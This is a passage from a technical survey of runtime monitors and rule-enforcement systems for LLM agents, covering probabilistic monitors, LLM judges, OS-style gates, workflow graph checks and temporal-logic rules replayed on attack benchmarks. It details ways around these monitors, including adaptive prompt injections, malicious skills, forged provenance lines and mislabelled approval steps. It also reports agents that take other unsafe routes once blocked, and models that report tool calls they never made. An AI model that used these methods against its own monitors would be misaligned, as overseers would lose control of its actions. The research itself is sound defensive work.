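The bound assumes that the chosen facts capture everything that affects what happens next, and it does not cover errors caused by omitted facts. It also requires enough runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that 185 to 1,016 runs would be enough for their driving scenarios, and 530 to 100,000 for the household tasks, where they wanted a stronger guarantee. They used 30 in each, so their experiments test whether the monitor is useful but do not certify it.

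An attacker undermines a further condition, that future runs resemble the recorded ones. The recorded frequency of a move from state s to state t is an average over the inputs x that the agent happened to receive:

P(t | s) = Σₓ D(x | s) · P(t | s, x)

Here D is the distribution of inputs. ProbGuard samples inputs uniformly by default, but a developer who knows the real distribution can use it instead. An attacker who writes the input looks for the x that makes the unsafe move most likely, rather than drawing x from a distribution the developer knows.

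Suppose a firm records 10,000 ordinary runs of the contract workflow, and a delegate posts text to an outside address in ten of them. The monitor therefore estimates the risk at 0.1%. An attacker then submits a contract that makes the delegate do this nine times out of ten. If the monitor tracks only whether a contract is open and whether a delegate is formatting a summary, the state is the same as before, and so is the estimate. Recording another million ordinary runs would make the estimate more precise for ordinary contracts, but wouldn't bring it closer to the 90% risk for this one.

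*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes a monitor that learns while the agent works, so its model can follow changes in behaviour. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the actions an agent chooses from their uncertain results. In a proof of concept with a program-repair agent, the monitor estimates the chance of a successful repair and the expected number of steps. An operator could use these figures to stop an agent that is repeating steps without making progress.

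A monitor that learns during deployment still has this problem, because it learns about a new kind of input only from runs that contain it, and one such run may be enough to leak the contract. Koohestani addresses unpredictable behaviour rather than attacks, but suggests stochastic games as future work for multi-agent systems. A game model includes another player's choices, so a guarantee could in principle cover the worst choice as well as the average one. The model would still need a description of how the agent responds to any text the attacker might write, and nobody has one.

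### Language models as judges

A language model can also serve as the monitor. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) place one between the agent and its tools. It receives the user's task and each tool result, and removes anything it judges to be an injection before passing the result on. On AgentDojo's static attacks, it caught 99.53% of injections with no false alarms, and the attack success rate fell to zero. The researchers then tried harder attacks on the Slack tasks, ending with an attacker that knew the defence and revised its text over ten rounds. By the last round, 30.0% of the attacks had succeeded.

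The 99.53% figure has the same limitation as ProbGuard's bound. It measures the judge's performance on one collection of attacks, and an attacker can write new ones. A judge that reads the attacker's text is also vulnerable because the attacker can write that text to influence the judge as well as the agent.

Of the four conditions for a guarantee, tamper resistance may still hold, because the attacker does not have to alter the judge or its instructions. But the judge fails the requirement that the monitor can compute whether the next action would break the policy, because it only estimates this. The proof that no run violates the policy does not hold when the monitor relies on an estimate.

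The same problem can arise one step earlier, when the rules are written. Progent enforces its rules with ordinary code, but a language model writes them from the user's request and updates them during the task. The model may write the wrong rule, even though the code applies each rule without error.

### Accidents and the cost of an attack

In defence of these monitors, most failures are not attacks. In the household tasks that Wang and colleagues set, the unmonitored agent behaved unsafely in 40.63% of runs and completed 59.38% of its tasks. With warnings in the prompt, unsafe behaviour fell to 14.07% and task completion to 47.74%. The strictest version, which halted the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42% of tasks. In the driving scenarios, false alarms depended heavily on the threshold, with none at θ = 0.3 and one in every safe scenario at θ =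 0.7. Driving still requires some kind of prediction, because a rule that reacts only at the moment of collision would be of little use.

Imperfect monitors also make attacks harder and less damaging. When Deep and colleagues stacked all their defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above 0.10. Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that only a much more capable attacker can get past their judge. Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks defeated every detector they tried, still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. How much the added difficulty matters depends on the attacker. Ma and colleagues succeeded with six rounds of revision by a rented language model, so an attack can take little effort. An operator can make attacks considerably harder by noticing blocked attempts and cutting the attacker off. If attempts are independent, an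 attacker cut off after five has only about a 5% chance of getting past the 99% filter.

Ferrando sensibly proposes using language models to predict what an agent will do next, so that warnings can come earlier. But "monitor synthesis and enforcement must remain formal", and the system should discard predictions it cannot rely on. Adding a monitor never weakens an existing one, so an operator can add a judge or a risk estimate to a fixed rule and keep the guarantee, as long as the estimate cannot permit something the rule would have stopped.

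### What an attacker can do about a fixed rule

While the four conditions of the guarantee hold, an adversary cannot defeat a correct rule in ordinary code by trying repeatedly. Each attempt has zero chance of success, so the formula for repeated attempts gives a total of zero for any number of attempts. An adaptive adversary therefore has to get around the rule.

An attacker can look for something that the rule omits. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.4-mini, attacks got past CaMeL in 1.8% of cases, and every success was in the travel tasks. The adaptive attacker did no better there than the static one, which suggests a gap in the rules that both could use. The gap may be an unlisted sink or a harmful action within the authority the user has already granted.

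The attacker's other option is to change the data the rule checks. If a rule allows a payment only when the account number came from the user, an attacker who can forge the record of where the number came from can get the payment approved even though the monitor applies the rule correctly.

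## Why schedulers, system calls and state graphs do not bring their guarantees with them

Operating systems have enforced fixed rules on untrusted programs for decades. The kernel, the core of the operating system, stops an ordinary program from reading another program's memory or monopolizing the processor. Designers of agent software have borrowed much of the vocabulary of operating systems. How much of the security they also get depends partly on the role they give the language model.

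*LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (2023) compared the model to the kernel, the context window to memory, and external storage to the file system. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, instead compare the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the kernel. The choice matters because the kernel belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold. If the model is the kernel, an attacker who manipulates the model also controls enforcement. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, compare the model to a processor, but caution that such a resemblance is not yet a theory.

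### System calls

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, such as to open a file or send data over a network. It is the only way into the kernel, so a check there covers every such request. The interface is also narrow. The call that opens a file, for example, takes a path, some flags and a mode, and a published standard specifies its effects. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, point out that engineers can therefore analyse a program's calls before it runs and have the kernel refuse calls that the program should never make.

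*AIOS* (2024) applies the idea to agents. It breaks each agent's request into its own kind of system calls, which query the model, read memory, use storage or run a tool. However, it runs on top of an ordinary operating system, and calling an interface a system call does not prevent agents from bypassing it.

Pirch and colleagues explain that on Unix-like systems, almost every attempt to read stored data goes through a single call named "read". But an agent can read the same file with any of several command-line programs, and its skills (add-on packages of instructions and software) may include others. A malicious skill can also change the list of directories in which the system looks for programs, so the harness may run the attacker's program under the name of a trusted tool.

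The researchers devised 16 attacks and tried them on four open-source agents, skipping a few that did not apply to a particular agent. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. No agent resisted every attack. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw unchanged inside a container (an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network), stopped five, including attempts to overwrite the agent's own code and to collect its credentials. It did not stop the agent from sending messages to strangers. Engineers can therefore recover some of the mediation that system calls provided, but they have to build it from containers, network filters and file permissions, and small mistakes matter. An attacker could still change IronClaw's configuration, even though its developers had made security their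 main goal.

The specified effect is harder to recover. In an example from Steinder and Franke, an agent reads the request "clean up old records" and calls a tool named delete_records with a wildcard, which can match many records at once. The call may be well formed, with an approved tool and an argument of the right type, and the database may execute the tool's code correctly. But the interface doesn't specify how many records the call will delete, whether anyone can restore them, or whether the user wanted them deleted.

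System calls do not check what the user wants, so the call that deletes a file works the same way even if the user wanted to keep it. In ordinary software, a developer decides in advance when the program will delete something, and other people can read and test the code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent has no such developer. It has only a request in everyday language, and the model works out the actions as it goes. Giving an agent a system-call interface therefore does not give it a fixed program that people can inspect and test before it runs.

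Steinder and Franke propose that platforms classify tool calls as reversible, compensable (someone can make up for the effect afterwards) or irreversible, and require extra authorisation for the irreversible ones. This would turn part of the problem into a rule a monitor can enforce. For example, the monitor could count the matching records before a deletion and ask the user to approve any deletion of more than a hundred, but an agent that misread the request could still delete ninety records the user needed.

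### Schedulers

A scheduler controls which program uses the processor and for how long. It can interrupt a program at any moment, so a program stuck in an endless loop cannot lock out the others. This works regardless of what a program is computing, but it requires a resource that the scheduler can measure and withhold.

*AIOS* has a central scheduler with separate queues for the model, memory, storage and tools. A scheduler for agents has to track more than an ordinary one. Steinder and Franke observe that nobody knows in advance how many times an agent will query its model, and that an agent may keep revising its plan without making progress. They therefore want quotas on tokens, tool calls, elapsed time and money.

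Such quotas carry over well because software can count all of these things. "No more than 50 tool calls" is a safety property, and a monitor that can refuse the 51st call can enforce it even if an attacker wrote everything the agent has read. The quota limits the damage from a runaway agent but does little to protect the contract workflow, where the attacker needs only one call.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a much more elaborate version for supercomputers, built by the company Enclawed. An agent can start a simulation with a single command that commits thousands of node-hours (one machine running for one hour each). Before the command runs, a gate made of ordinary code determines which program it would start, on how many machines and for how long, and checks this against the site's policy. The gate blocks any launch that it cannot fully parse.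 It also keeps a running total of node-hours and blocks launches that would exceed the budget.

After the launch, each process in the job has a supervisor program and a lease, a short-term permission that the system has to keep renewing. The supervisor pauses the process if the lease runs out and kills it if a security device attached to the machine reports tampering.

In one experiment, 16 agents running on a small open model each had to simulate a fluid at an assigned temperature and report its pressure. Metere planted instructions for four of them, two in notes that the agents had to read and two in the task itself. The instructions ordered a job with 64 processes and another that would archive the user's home directory. Over five runs, the gate refused all 24 planted launches that the agents attempted and allowed all 108 legitimate ones.

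Everything ran on a single computer and the planted text never changed, so these counts are modest evidence about an adaptive adversary. A better reason for confidence is that the gate's decision depends only on the policy and the command, so an attacker who has manipulated the agent cannot use persuasive text to change the decision on a given command.

The gate's code still has to be correct. During development, it counted a request for two machines with 32 processes each as two processes in total. It also did not account for commands that change directory before launching a script, so it could inspect one file while the scheduler ran another. Metere fixed both errors. Either would have broken the guarantee, because the gate could not compute whether a launch was within policy from the wrong count, and inspecting the wrong file meant it was not checking what would run.

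The gate worked as intended throughout, since the agents' launches were all within policy, but their scientific results were poor. In the last of three versions of the main test, only five of the 16 agents reported a pressure within 1% of the value in their own simulation's log. One reported 2,606 when the logged value was 1.395, because it had summed the readings instead of averaging them. In an earlier version, which described the settings in prose, 12 agents ran the simulation with its default settings rather than their own, and none of the 16 reported a correct result.

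A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but the gate would not detect the remaining ones, or a parameter that a hijacked agent changed on purpose. For calculations with serious consequences, Metere tells sites to set the input files and parameters themselves, run the job under an account the agent cannot use, recompute each result from the simulation's own output, and independently verify every number that feeds a decision. Recomputing a result is feasible here because simple code can average a column of pressures, but no comparable code can check the summary of a contract.

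### State graphs

A state graph describes a program as a set of states and the possible moves between them. Model checking can follow every path through the graph and prove that none reaches a forbidden state. The proof also holds for the program if the graph includes every move the program can make.

Developers use LangGraph, a popular library for building agents, to write a workflow as a graph. LangChain's *Graph API* documentation for the library defines nodes as functions that carry out the workflow's steps and edges as fixed or conditional transitions between them. The nodes read and update a shared state.

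*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) uses these graphs to check workflows before they run. Its tool extracts the graph from workflows written in LangGraph and three similar frameworks, so developers don't have to describe the workflow again for the checker. In one example, an assistant sorts incoming emails, drafts replies and sends them. The developer has added a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forgotten to connect it to the sending step, so these emails silently get stuck. The tool reports the path to the dead end.

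It makes six structural checks:

- The workflow can reach every exit.
- Every node that the workflow can reach leads on to an exit.
- No node other than an exit is a dead end.
- Every edge out of a branching node carries the label "conditional".
- Every tool node names its tools.
- The workflow includes a step for human approval.

An optional, stricter check removes every human approval step from the graph and looks for a path from the start to a sensitive tool. If it finds one, the workflow can use that tool without anyone's approval.

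The tool can also check rules about the order of events by combining the graph with an automaton. For example, it can check the rule No Send after FileRead on a workflow whose four nodes open a contract, summarise it, format the summary and send it. The search tracks pairs of a node and an automaton state. It starts at the opening node with "no file read yet", changes to "file read" once the contract is open, and reaches the sending node with "file read", which the rule forbids. For a graph with |V| nodes and an automaton with |Q| states, there are at most |V| × |Q| pairs, or eight here, so the search always finishes. Agentproof's own rule language offers seven forms of rule, such as a ban on a particular tool or a requirement that a review follow a draft.

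If the search finds no forbidden pair, no run of the declared graph can break the rule. The search allows the workflow to take any edge at a branch, even one the model would never choose. This causes some false alarms, but it also means that the proof covers the worst path, so an attacker cannot break the rule by persuading a branching node to choose it.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, with typical mistakes included. It found structural defects in five workflows and a missing approval step in ten, though some of those ten were low-risk tasks that arguably needed no approval. In one workflow it also found a missing review that ten random runs had not revealed. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes. Because the researchers chose the mistakes, the results are evidence that the tool can find them, but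 not of how common they are in real workflows.

The tool's threat model includes developers' mistakes and attackers who can edit a workflow's definition but not the checking software. It excludes prompt injection. Xavier and colleagues have not yet tested the tool against an attacker who edits the definition. In LangGraph workflows, the tool recognises a human approval step by the word "human" in its name, so an attacker could presumably pass off another step as human approval by putting that word in its name. If the graph changes during a run, someone has to check it again.

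Graphs change during a run when an orchestrator creates delegates as it needs them. Steinder and Franke contrast this with the channels between ordinary processes, which designers know in advance. LangGraph has one feature that starts nodes dynamically and another that lets a node choose its successor as it runs, although LangChain advises that most graphs need neither. The harness could hold back each new delegate until the tool has checked the enlarged graph, and the checks are fast enough for this. This again requires complete mediation, so the engineering problem is to ensure that no delegate can start before the check.

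Rechecking the graph does not detect an attack carried in a message's text. In the contract workflow, the graph has the same edge from the orchestrator to the formatting delegate whether the message is a harmless summary or the attacker's instruction. If the graph allowed no sending after the workflow opened the contract, the covenants would be safe from this attack whatever the message contained. But if the user wants the summary emailed to a colleague, the graph has to include a sending node, and that node is the same whether the address belongs to the colleague or the attacker. A monitor has to check the address in the tool call to tell the two apart.

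### Replaying a failure

When an ordinary program fails, engineers usually rerun it with the same inputs to reproduce the failure, and again after a repair to confirm that the failure is gone. Steinder and Franke note that this does not work for agents, because the same inputs can lead to different actions each time.

Suppose an agent leaks a particular contract in 10% of runs, and a developer makes a change that has no effect. The next run still has a 90% chance of not leaking the contract. If the runs are independent, the probability of an unbroken streak of clean runs doesn't fall below 5% until the 29th run (0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%). Even a streak that long is evidence only about leaks of that contract.

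A monitor's decisions are easier to replay. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose recording everything that influenced each decision, including the policy version and any classifier's output. An auditor could then recompute the decision without rerunning the model.

### Does random behaviour need new foundations?

Steinder and Franke divide the problems into two groups. Some arise because agents act on the outside world, often irreversibly, and engineers can deal with these by extending existing mechanisms. Others arise because an agent's behaviour is random, and Steinder and Franke argue that these require new formal foundations. They accept that runtime verification of agents is possible, but only with a complete formal specification of what the agent is meant to do, and how to write one remains an open problem.

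A monitor can enforce a single rule without a complete specification of the agent's job, although verifying that the agent did the whole job properly might require one. To keep a contract's text from reaching unapproved addresses, the monitor needs only a rule forbidding that, together with complete mediation, a trustworthy trace and tamper resistance. The guarantee holds even if the agent chooses its actions at random.

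Randomness is also not the main danger in these examples. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt could still misread "clean up old records" or follow the planted clause in the contract, and it would then make the same mistake every time.

Christodorescu and colleagues identify four obstacles, but only one, the probabilistic trusted computing base, is mainly about chance. Hardware enforces memory protection every time, so it is a good foundation for security. A model that decides which actions to allow is right only most of the time, and Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on it. This is a fair objection to using language models as judges, but when ordinary code makes the decision, the model is no longer part of the trusted computing base.

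Another obstacle is that the policy changes with the task. A user might ask an agent to comment on issue 745 on a software project's website, which requires write access to one comment box and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then it may have read text from strangers. A monitor could enforce a suitable policy for each request once somebody has written it. But if a language model writes the policy, the guarantee depends on the model again.

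It can also be unclear where to place the monitor. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A monitor at that level could cover every action and still not distinguish a click that buys something from one that turns a page. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, because the difference is visible in those messages. This makes more policies enforceable, but mediation is complete only if the agent cannot act outside the browser.

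The last obstacle is that agents have good reasons to accept new instructions during a run. For example, an agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, so a monitor cannot block all instructions that arrive after the user's request. Web browsers have a similar problem with scripts that a page loads while it is open, but a browser usually records the address each script came from and can restrict the script accordingly. Agents rarely have such a record for the instructions they read. Without one, a monitor has no trustworthy trace for checking a rule that depends on who wrote an instruction, although a rule that only limits where data may go does not need the author's identity.

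Sharma and Shah argue that an agent's reasoning may remain random as long as the boundary between the agent and the outside world is deterministic. In their design, everything the model produces is only a proposal. Fixed code checks each proposal and carries it out or refuses it, and no action with outside effects may happen without its approval. The trusted computing base contains the code that decides on, executes and records actions, but no language models or summarisers. Lin and colleagues similarly separate a probabilistic part that computes from a deterministic part that controls.

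This design fits the four premises well, but determinism alone guarantees little. A gate that approves everything is deterministic, and so was Metere's gate when it counted two processes instead of 64. The gate's decisions also have to be correct, and some of them depend on what the content means. Sharma and Shah accept that classifying sensitive data may require a probabilistic classifier outside the trusted computing base, in which case the fixed code enforces the classifier's mistakes too.

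A deterministic boundary is enough for rules about destinations, amounts and the number of calls, if the other premises hold. Steinder and Franke's request for new theory is more persuasive for rules about meaning, such as a rule that a deletion must match what the user asked for.

Judging each action correctly on its own may not be enough, because permitted actions can together cause harm, as the calendar agent's disclosures did. Sharma and Shah warn that an agent could gradually weaken a system's configuration in the same way. To prevent this, the monitor has to judge each action together with the actions before it.

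## Rules over the history of a run, and whether the record can be trusted

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes two runs that differ only in their history. In both, a banking agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, the past transactions list the supplier's account, and the agent pays that account. In the other, the inbox contains an attacker's instruction to "pay the March difference". The past transactions are the same, but the agent pays an account whose number appears only in the attacker's email.

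Both runs end with the same kind of call, which names an account and an amount. Without a list of approved accounts, the monitor cannot tell from that call alone which payment the user wanted. A limit on the amount would not help if the attacker asks for an ordinary sum. The runs differ in where the account number came from, and a monitor can find that only in the record of earlier events.

Harm can also build up across calls that are each acceptable. In an example from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), an attacker asks an agent to compress an important document into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original because the archive contains it, and finally to delete all ZIP files to free up space. The last request destroys the only remaining copy. The attacker makes these requests directly, for instance through a compromised account, and does not need to plant text.

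Li and colleagues wrote software that generates such chains, checks in a simulated environment that every call works, and then tries to persuade an agent to take the final step. The attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across eight agents. For the earlier steps, the software gave each agent an invented conversation in which it had already complied, so the figure measures only how readily agents take the final step.

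### A rule about earlier events

A suitable rule for the banking agent is that a transfer to an account p requires that p was a known payee earlier. Here "known" means that account data from earlier in the run lists p as the sender or recipient of a payment. As a formula, the rule is:

□ ∀p. ( transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p) )

The box □ means "at every point in the run", ∀p means "for every account p", the arrow means "requires that", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier point". The monitor looks for a violation, which is a transfer to an account that has never been a known payee (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

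transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p)

Operators such as □ and ◆ belong to temporal logic, which describes the order of events. The variable p makes this a first-order temporal logic, in which a rule can refer to the data inside events. Without p, the rule would need a separate clause for every account number, and nobody can list those in advance.

The monitor needs more memory than the two-state automaton for No Send after FileRead, because it has to store every payee it has observed. The rule is still a safety property, so a monitor in front of the payment tool can enforce it if the other conditions of the guarantee hold.

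The study uses a version called metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time limits. One of its rules allows an agent to export data only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. The researchers tested this rule with MonPoly, an existing program that checks formulas in this logic. MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. The researchers wrote these logs themselves, so the test shows that the logic can express the rule but not how often it would be useful.

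A programmer could implement any of these rules in ordinary code, but a formula puts the whole rule in one place, where other people can audit it, and the same engine can check it in every application.

### Replaying recorded attacks

The researchers tested such rules without running an agent. They converted recordings of agents' tool calls, published by several benchmarks, into lists of events and checked these against the rules. One set of recordings came from AgentDojo, for which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. AgentDojo's code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account after each run to determine whether the attack succeeded. The other recordings were the 483 STAC chains and the records in *R-Judge* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether language models recognise risky behaviour by agents.

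The study begins with five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one type of action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings.

| Recorded runs | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o, no defence) | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
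| STAC | 71.8% of 483 attack chains | The benchmark has none |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

If the monitor had enforced the rules, it would have stopped an action in each flagged harmless run. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, which is still early enough if the monitor can block the call.

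These figures are weak evidence for temporal logic. The AgentDojo recordings contain none of the approvals the rules require, so the rules flagged every action of the listed types. A list of risky tool names would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where users often want to pay someone, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 19 of 24 harmless runs. The researchers conclude that rules this coarse can select runs for a person to review, but are not precise enough to block actions.

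Most harmful records in R-Judge involve leaked private information, misinformation or unsafe advice. The harm in these records depends on what a text means, so a rule about the order and type of tool calls can't detect it.

The rules also depend on how the researchers sorted tools into types, which they did by searching the tools' names for certain strings. At first, a name containing "ack", for "acknowledge", counted as an approval. Those letters also occur in "slack", so inviting someone to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and stopped the rules from flagging anything for the rest of the run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

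MonPoly and two other existing engines, one of which has a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC chains. This is good evidence that they evaluate the formula correctly. But all three used the same sorted events, so their agreement doesn't show that the researchers sorted those events correctly.

The payee rule uses the history of the run and cannot flag a payment to an account already listed there, no matter who requested it. On 25 harmless banking runs, it flagged 24%, compared with 44% for the general rule about payments. It also detected fewer of the successful attacks, 70.0% compared with 79.2%.

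Twenty-five runs are a small sample, so the researchers also pooled 700 harmless banking runs from many models. The payee rule cleared 75 runs that the general rule had flagged. It could not flag any additional runs, because it fires only where the general rule also fires. A similar rule for office tasks allows emails only to people listed in the user's calendar, contacts or earlier messages. It reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 15.2% to 10.9%, but it also reduced detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

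### One planted line

The payee rule looks up known payees in the record, and an attacker can write to part of that record. To test this, the researchers took each attacked run that the rule had flagged and added one line naming the attacker's account in the format of an account entry. The rule then accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94.0% of 403 banking runs. The same attack on the email rule reversed its verdict in 99.0% of 203 office runs. An ordinary sentence that mentioned the account or address reversed no verdicts, because the check recognised only text in the expected format.

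The agent was already going to pay the attacker. The added line changes only whether the monitor allows the payment, and it doesn't deceive any model. Nobody has tampered with the monitor, and every transfer still passes through it. The other three conditions for the guarantee hold, but without a trustworthy trace the rule no longer stops the payment.

Trusting only the results of tool calls is not enough to fix the problem, because planted text can also arrive in the form of a tool result. The email rule already ignored all other messages, and the attack still reversed 99% of its verdicts.

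The researchers instead changed the rule so that a payee's account counts as known only if it appears in the answer to a lookup that the agent itself issued. A planted line doesn't answer any such lookup, so the monitor ignores it. The success rate of the tested attacks fell to zero for both rules, while detection and the number of flagged harmless runs did not change. A test without an attacker would therefore have found no difference between the vulnerable version and the repaired one.

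The repair still works only if an attacker cannot forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it. The harness must also distinguish tools that return account records from tools that return text written by strangers, such as one that reads the inbox, even though the agent issues both kinds of request.

Even a genuine record can include the attacker, because the rule counts past senders as known payees. An attacker who had once sent the user a small payment would presumably qualify. The researchers also propose that an approval must name the exact payee and amount, which would help here. They further suggest that a trusted contact must date from before the current session, and that a new payee needs explicit confirmation. They could not test these conditions because the recordings lack the necessary information.

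### Who writes the record

A lookup rule needs reliable evidence of which answer belongs to which call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a harness that runs each tool and creates a receipt with the time, the tool's name, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the request and the answer. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model cannot access. The receipts are meant to catch models that report results of calls they never made, but the same receipts could support a lookup rule. A receipt shows that a tool returned a certain text, but the text may still be false.

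*Agent-Sentry* (2026) collects provenance by having the agent itself report where each argument came from, using instructions added to its system prompt and extra fields added to its tool calls. This requires no change to the tools, but the monitor then relies on the agent, which the attacker is trying to control. An agent that has followed a planted instruction might also report a false source.

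Who should hold the signing key depends on who needs to trust the record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that in several existing designs, the company operating the agent signs the receipts, so anyone else has to trust that company. It proposes that the service receiving the action sign them instead. A key held by the operator is enough to protect a bank customer from a stranger's email, provided no agent can use it.

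### What the recordings leave out

The researchers found neither approvals nor timestamps in 1,545 banking runs from AgentDojo. Better software for reading the recordings would not find any approvals, because none took place. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user cannot approve a proposed action. STAC conversations contain more user messages, but the user gives explicit permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483.

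For comparison, the researchers examined 1,980 recorded conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark with airline and retail tasks. Its rules require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of the conversations, the user gave explicit permission before a change. Agents' records can contain approvals, then, if the benchmark gives users a chance to approve. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot show how many attacks an approval rule would catch.

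None of the three attack benchmarks records how the state of the environment changes. In the ZIP file example, a rule that an agent must never delete the last copy of a document would stop the final step and still allow ordinary cleanup. But to enforce that rule, the monitor has to know which copies remain and what each archive contains.

The study therefore proposes that every event have twelve fields: time, actor, tool, type of action, object, recipient, data source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before the event, state after the event, and trust domain (a label for how far the monitor may trust the event's origin). With these fields, a monitor could check rules about approvals, elapsed time and the origin of data, and researchers could measure how well such rules work.

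The researchers say that the harness already has all this information when it calls a tool. This is clearly true of the time and the tool's name, but the source of the data is harder to determine. If the agent has copied an account number exactly, the harness can search for it in the texts it put in the prompt. It can't reliably trace a sentence that the model has rewritten, and a summary may no longer show who wrote the original text. An attacker may also be able to influence a field if the harness copies its value from text that strangers can write.

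### AgentSpec and VIGIL

Other researchers have built complete systems for enforcing rules on agents. In AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), a rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, a bank transfer can trigger a check on whether the recipient is in the user's family. If not, the system asks the user to confirm the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have a language model reconsider the step.

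Each check is a short function that receives the user's request and the history of the run. It can therefore depend on earlier events, but a programmer has to write the code that searches for them, because the rule language has no operator like ◆.

Using handwritten rules, AgentSpec intercepted more than 90% of the unsafe programs that a coding agent tried to run. In simulated household tasks, it prevented every hazardous action, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The checks took a few milliseconds. These are good results for known dangers, but the rules covered the same risk categories as the tests. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence at moderate risk of bias.

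Wang and his co-authors also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. The generated rules caught 87.26% of the risky programs and prevented five of eight traffic violations in a driving simulator. One of the household rules banned all pouring, which would also have stopped the robot from watering a plant.

VIGIL, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), has built-in forms for rules about the history of a run. One example concerns software that detects moving objects in dashcam video. An agent estimates how the camera moved, and a later step uses that estimate to find the objects. The rule requires the agent to validate the estimate before using it. In the recorded run, the agent validated only the final output, so each call looked correct on its own even though the result depended on an unchecked estimate.

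Like the payee rule, this rule requires x to be validated before that same x is used. VIGIL's rules take six forms. A rule can forbid an event, require another event before it, require another event after it, limit how many steps may pass before a required event, require a problem to be resolved by the end of the run, or forbid something until a certain event has happened. When a rule requires a later event, VIGIL waits until the end of the run to decide whether the agent broke it, so it cannot block the violation.

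For each decision, VIGIL passes the record and the rule to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. If the record contradicts a rule that the agent must already have satisfied, VIGIL blocks the pending call and identifies that call as the cause.

Li, Chen and their co-authors compared several systems on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule:

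| System | Violations detected (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge | 48 | 5 |

The comparison's setup favours VIGIL in two ways. VIGIL's developers translated the rules for AgentSpec themselves and gave them no memory of earlier events, although AgentSpec's checks can read the history. They also kept a violating run only if they could identify the violation from the record, which is the information VIGIL uses. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL detected 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the language-model judge detected 297 with 34. VIGIL's rules therefore have an advantage mainly in tasks where the order of events or the identity of a value matters.

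VIGIL assumes that the record of a run is complete, and its guarantee would depend on that assumption. The assumption failed in one of its remaining errors, where a script created an archive and deleted the original file without checking the archive in between. Both actions happened inside the script, so the record contained only the call that started it.

In another run, VIGIL blocked a harmless change to one calendar entry. The written policy restricted only bulk changes, but the language model that translated it into a formal rule had omitted the word "bulk". VIGIL rejects rules that name things absent from the run, but a rule can pass that check and still misstate the policy. The translating model also receives samples of text from the run, so an attacker may be able to influence the rules.

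*MENTOR* (2026) similarly combines rules about order with limits on the arguments of tool calls, and can stop the model from even generating a forbidden call. It uses a language model to label the user's task and some of the tools' answers, so rules that rely on those labels can fail when a label is wrong. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses temporal logic to score how well an agent followed a procedure. Its scoring is deterministic, so its measurements avoid this problem.

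### Monitors with a live agent

The replay of AgentDojo and STAC involved no live agent or attacker who could respond to the monitor. The recorded attacks were aimed at the agent, so 70.1% does not estimate how often the rules would catch someone trying to evade them. The result for the lookup rule covers only a few versions of one planted line.

A replay also cannot show what the agent would do after a monitor blocked one of its actions. Dantas and colleagues cite a study on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

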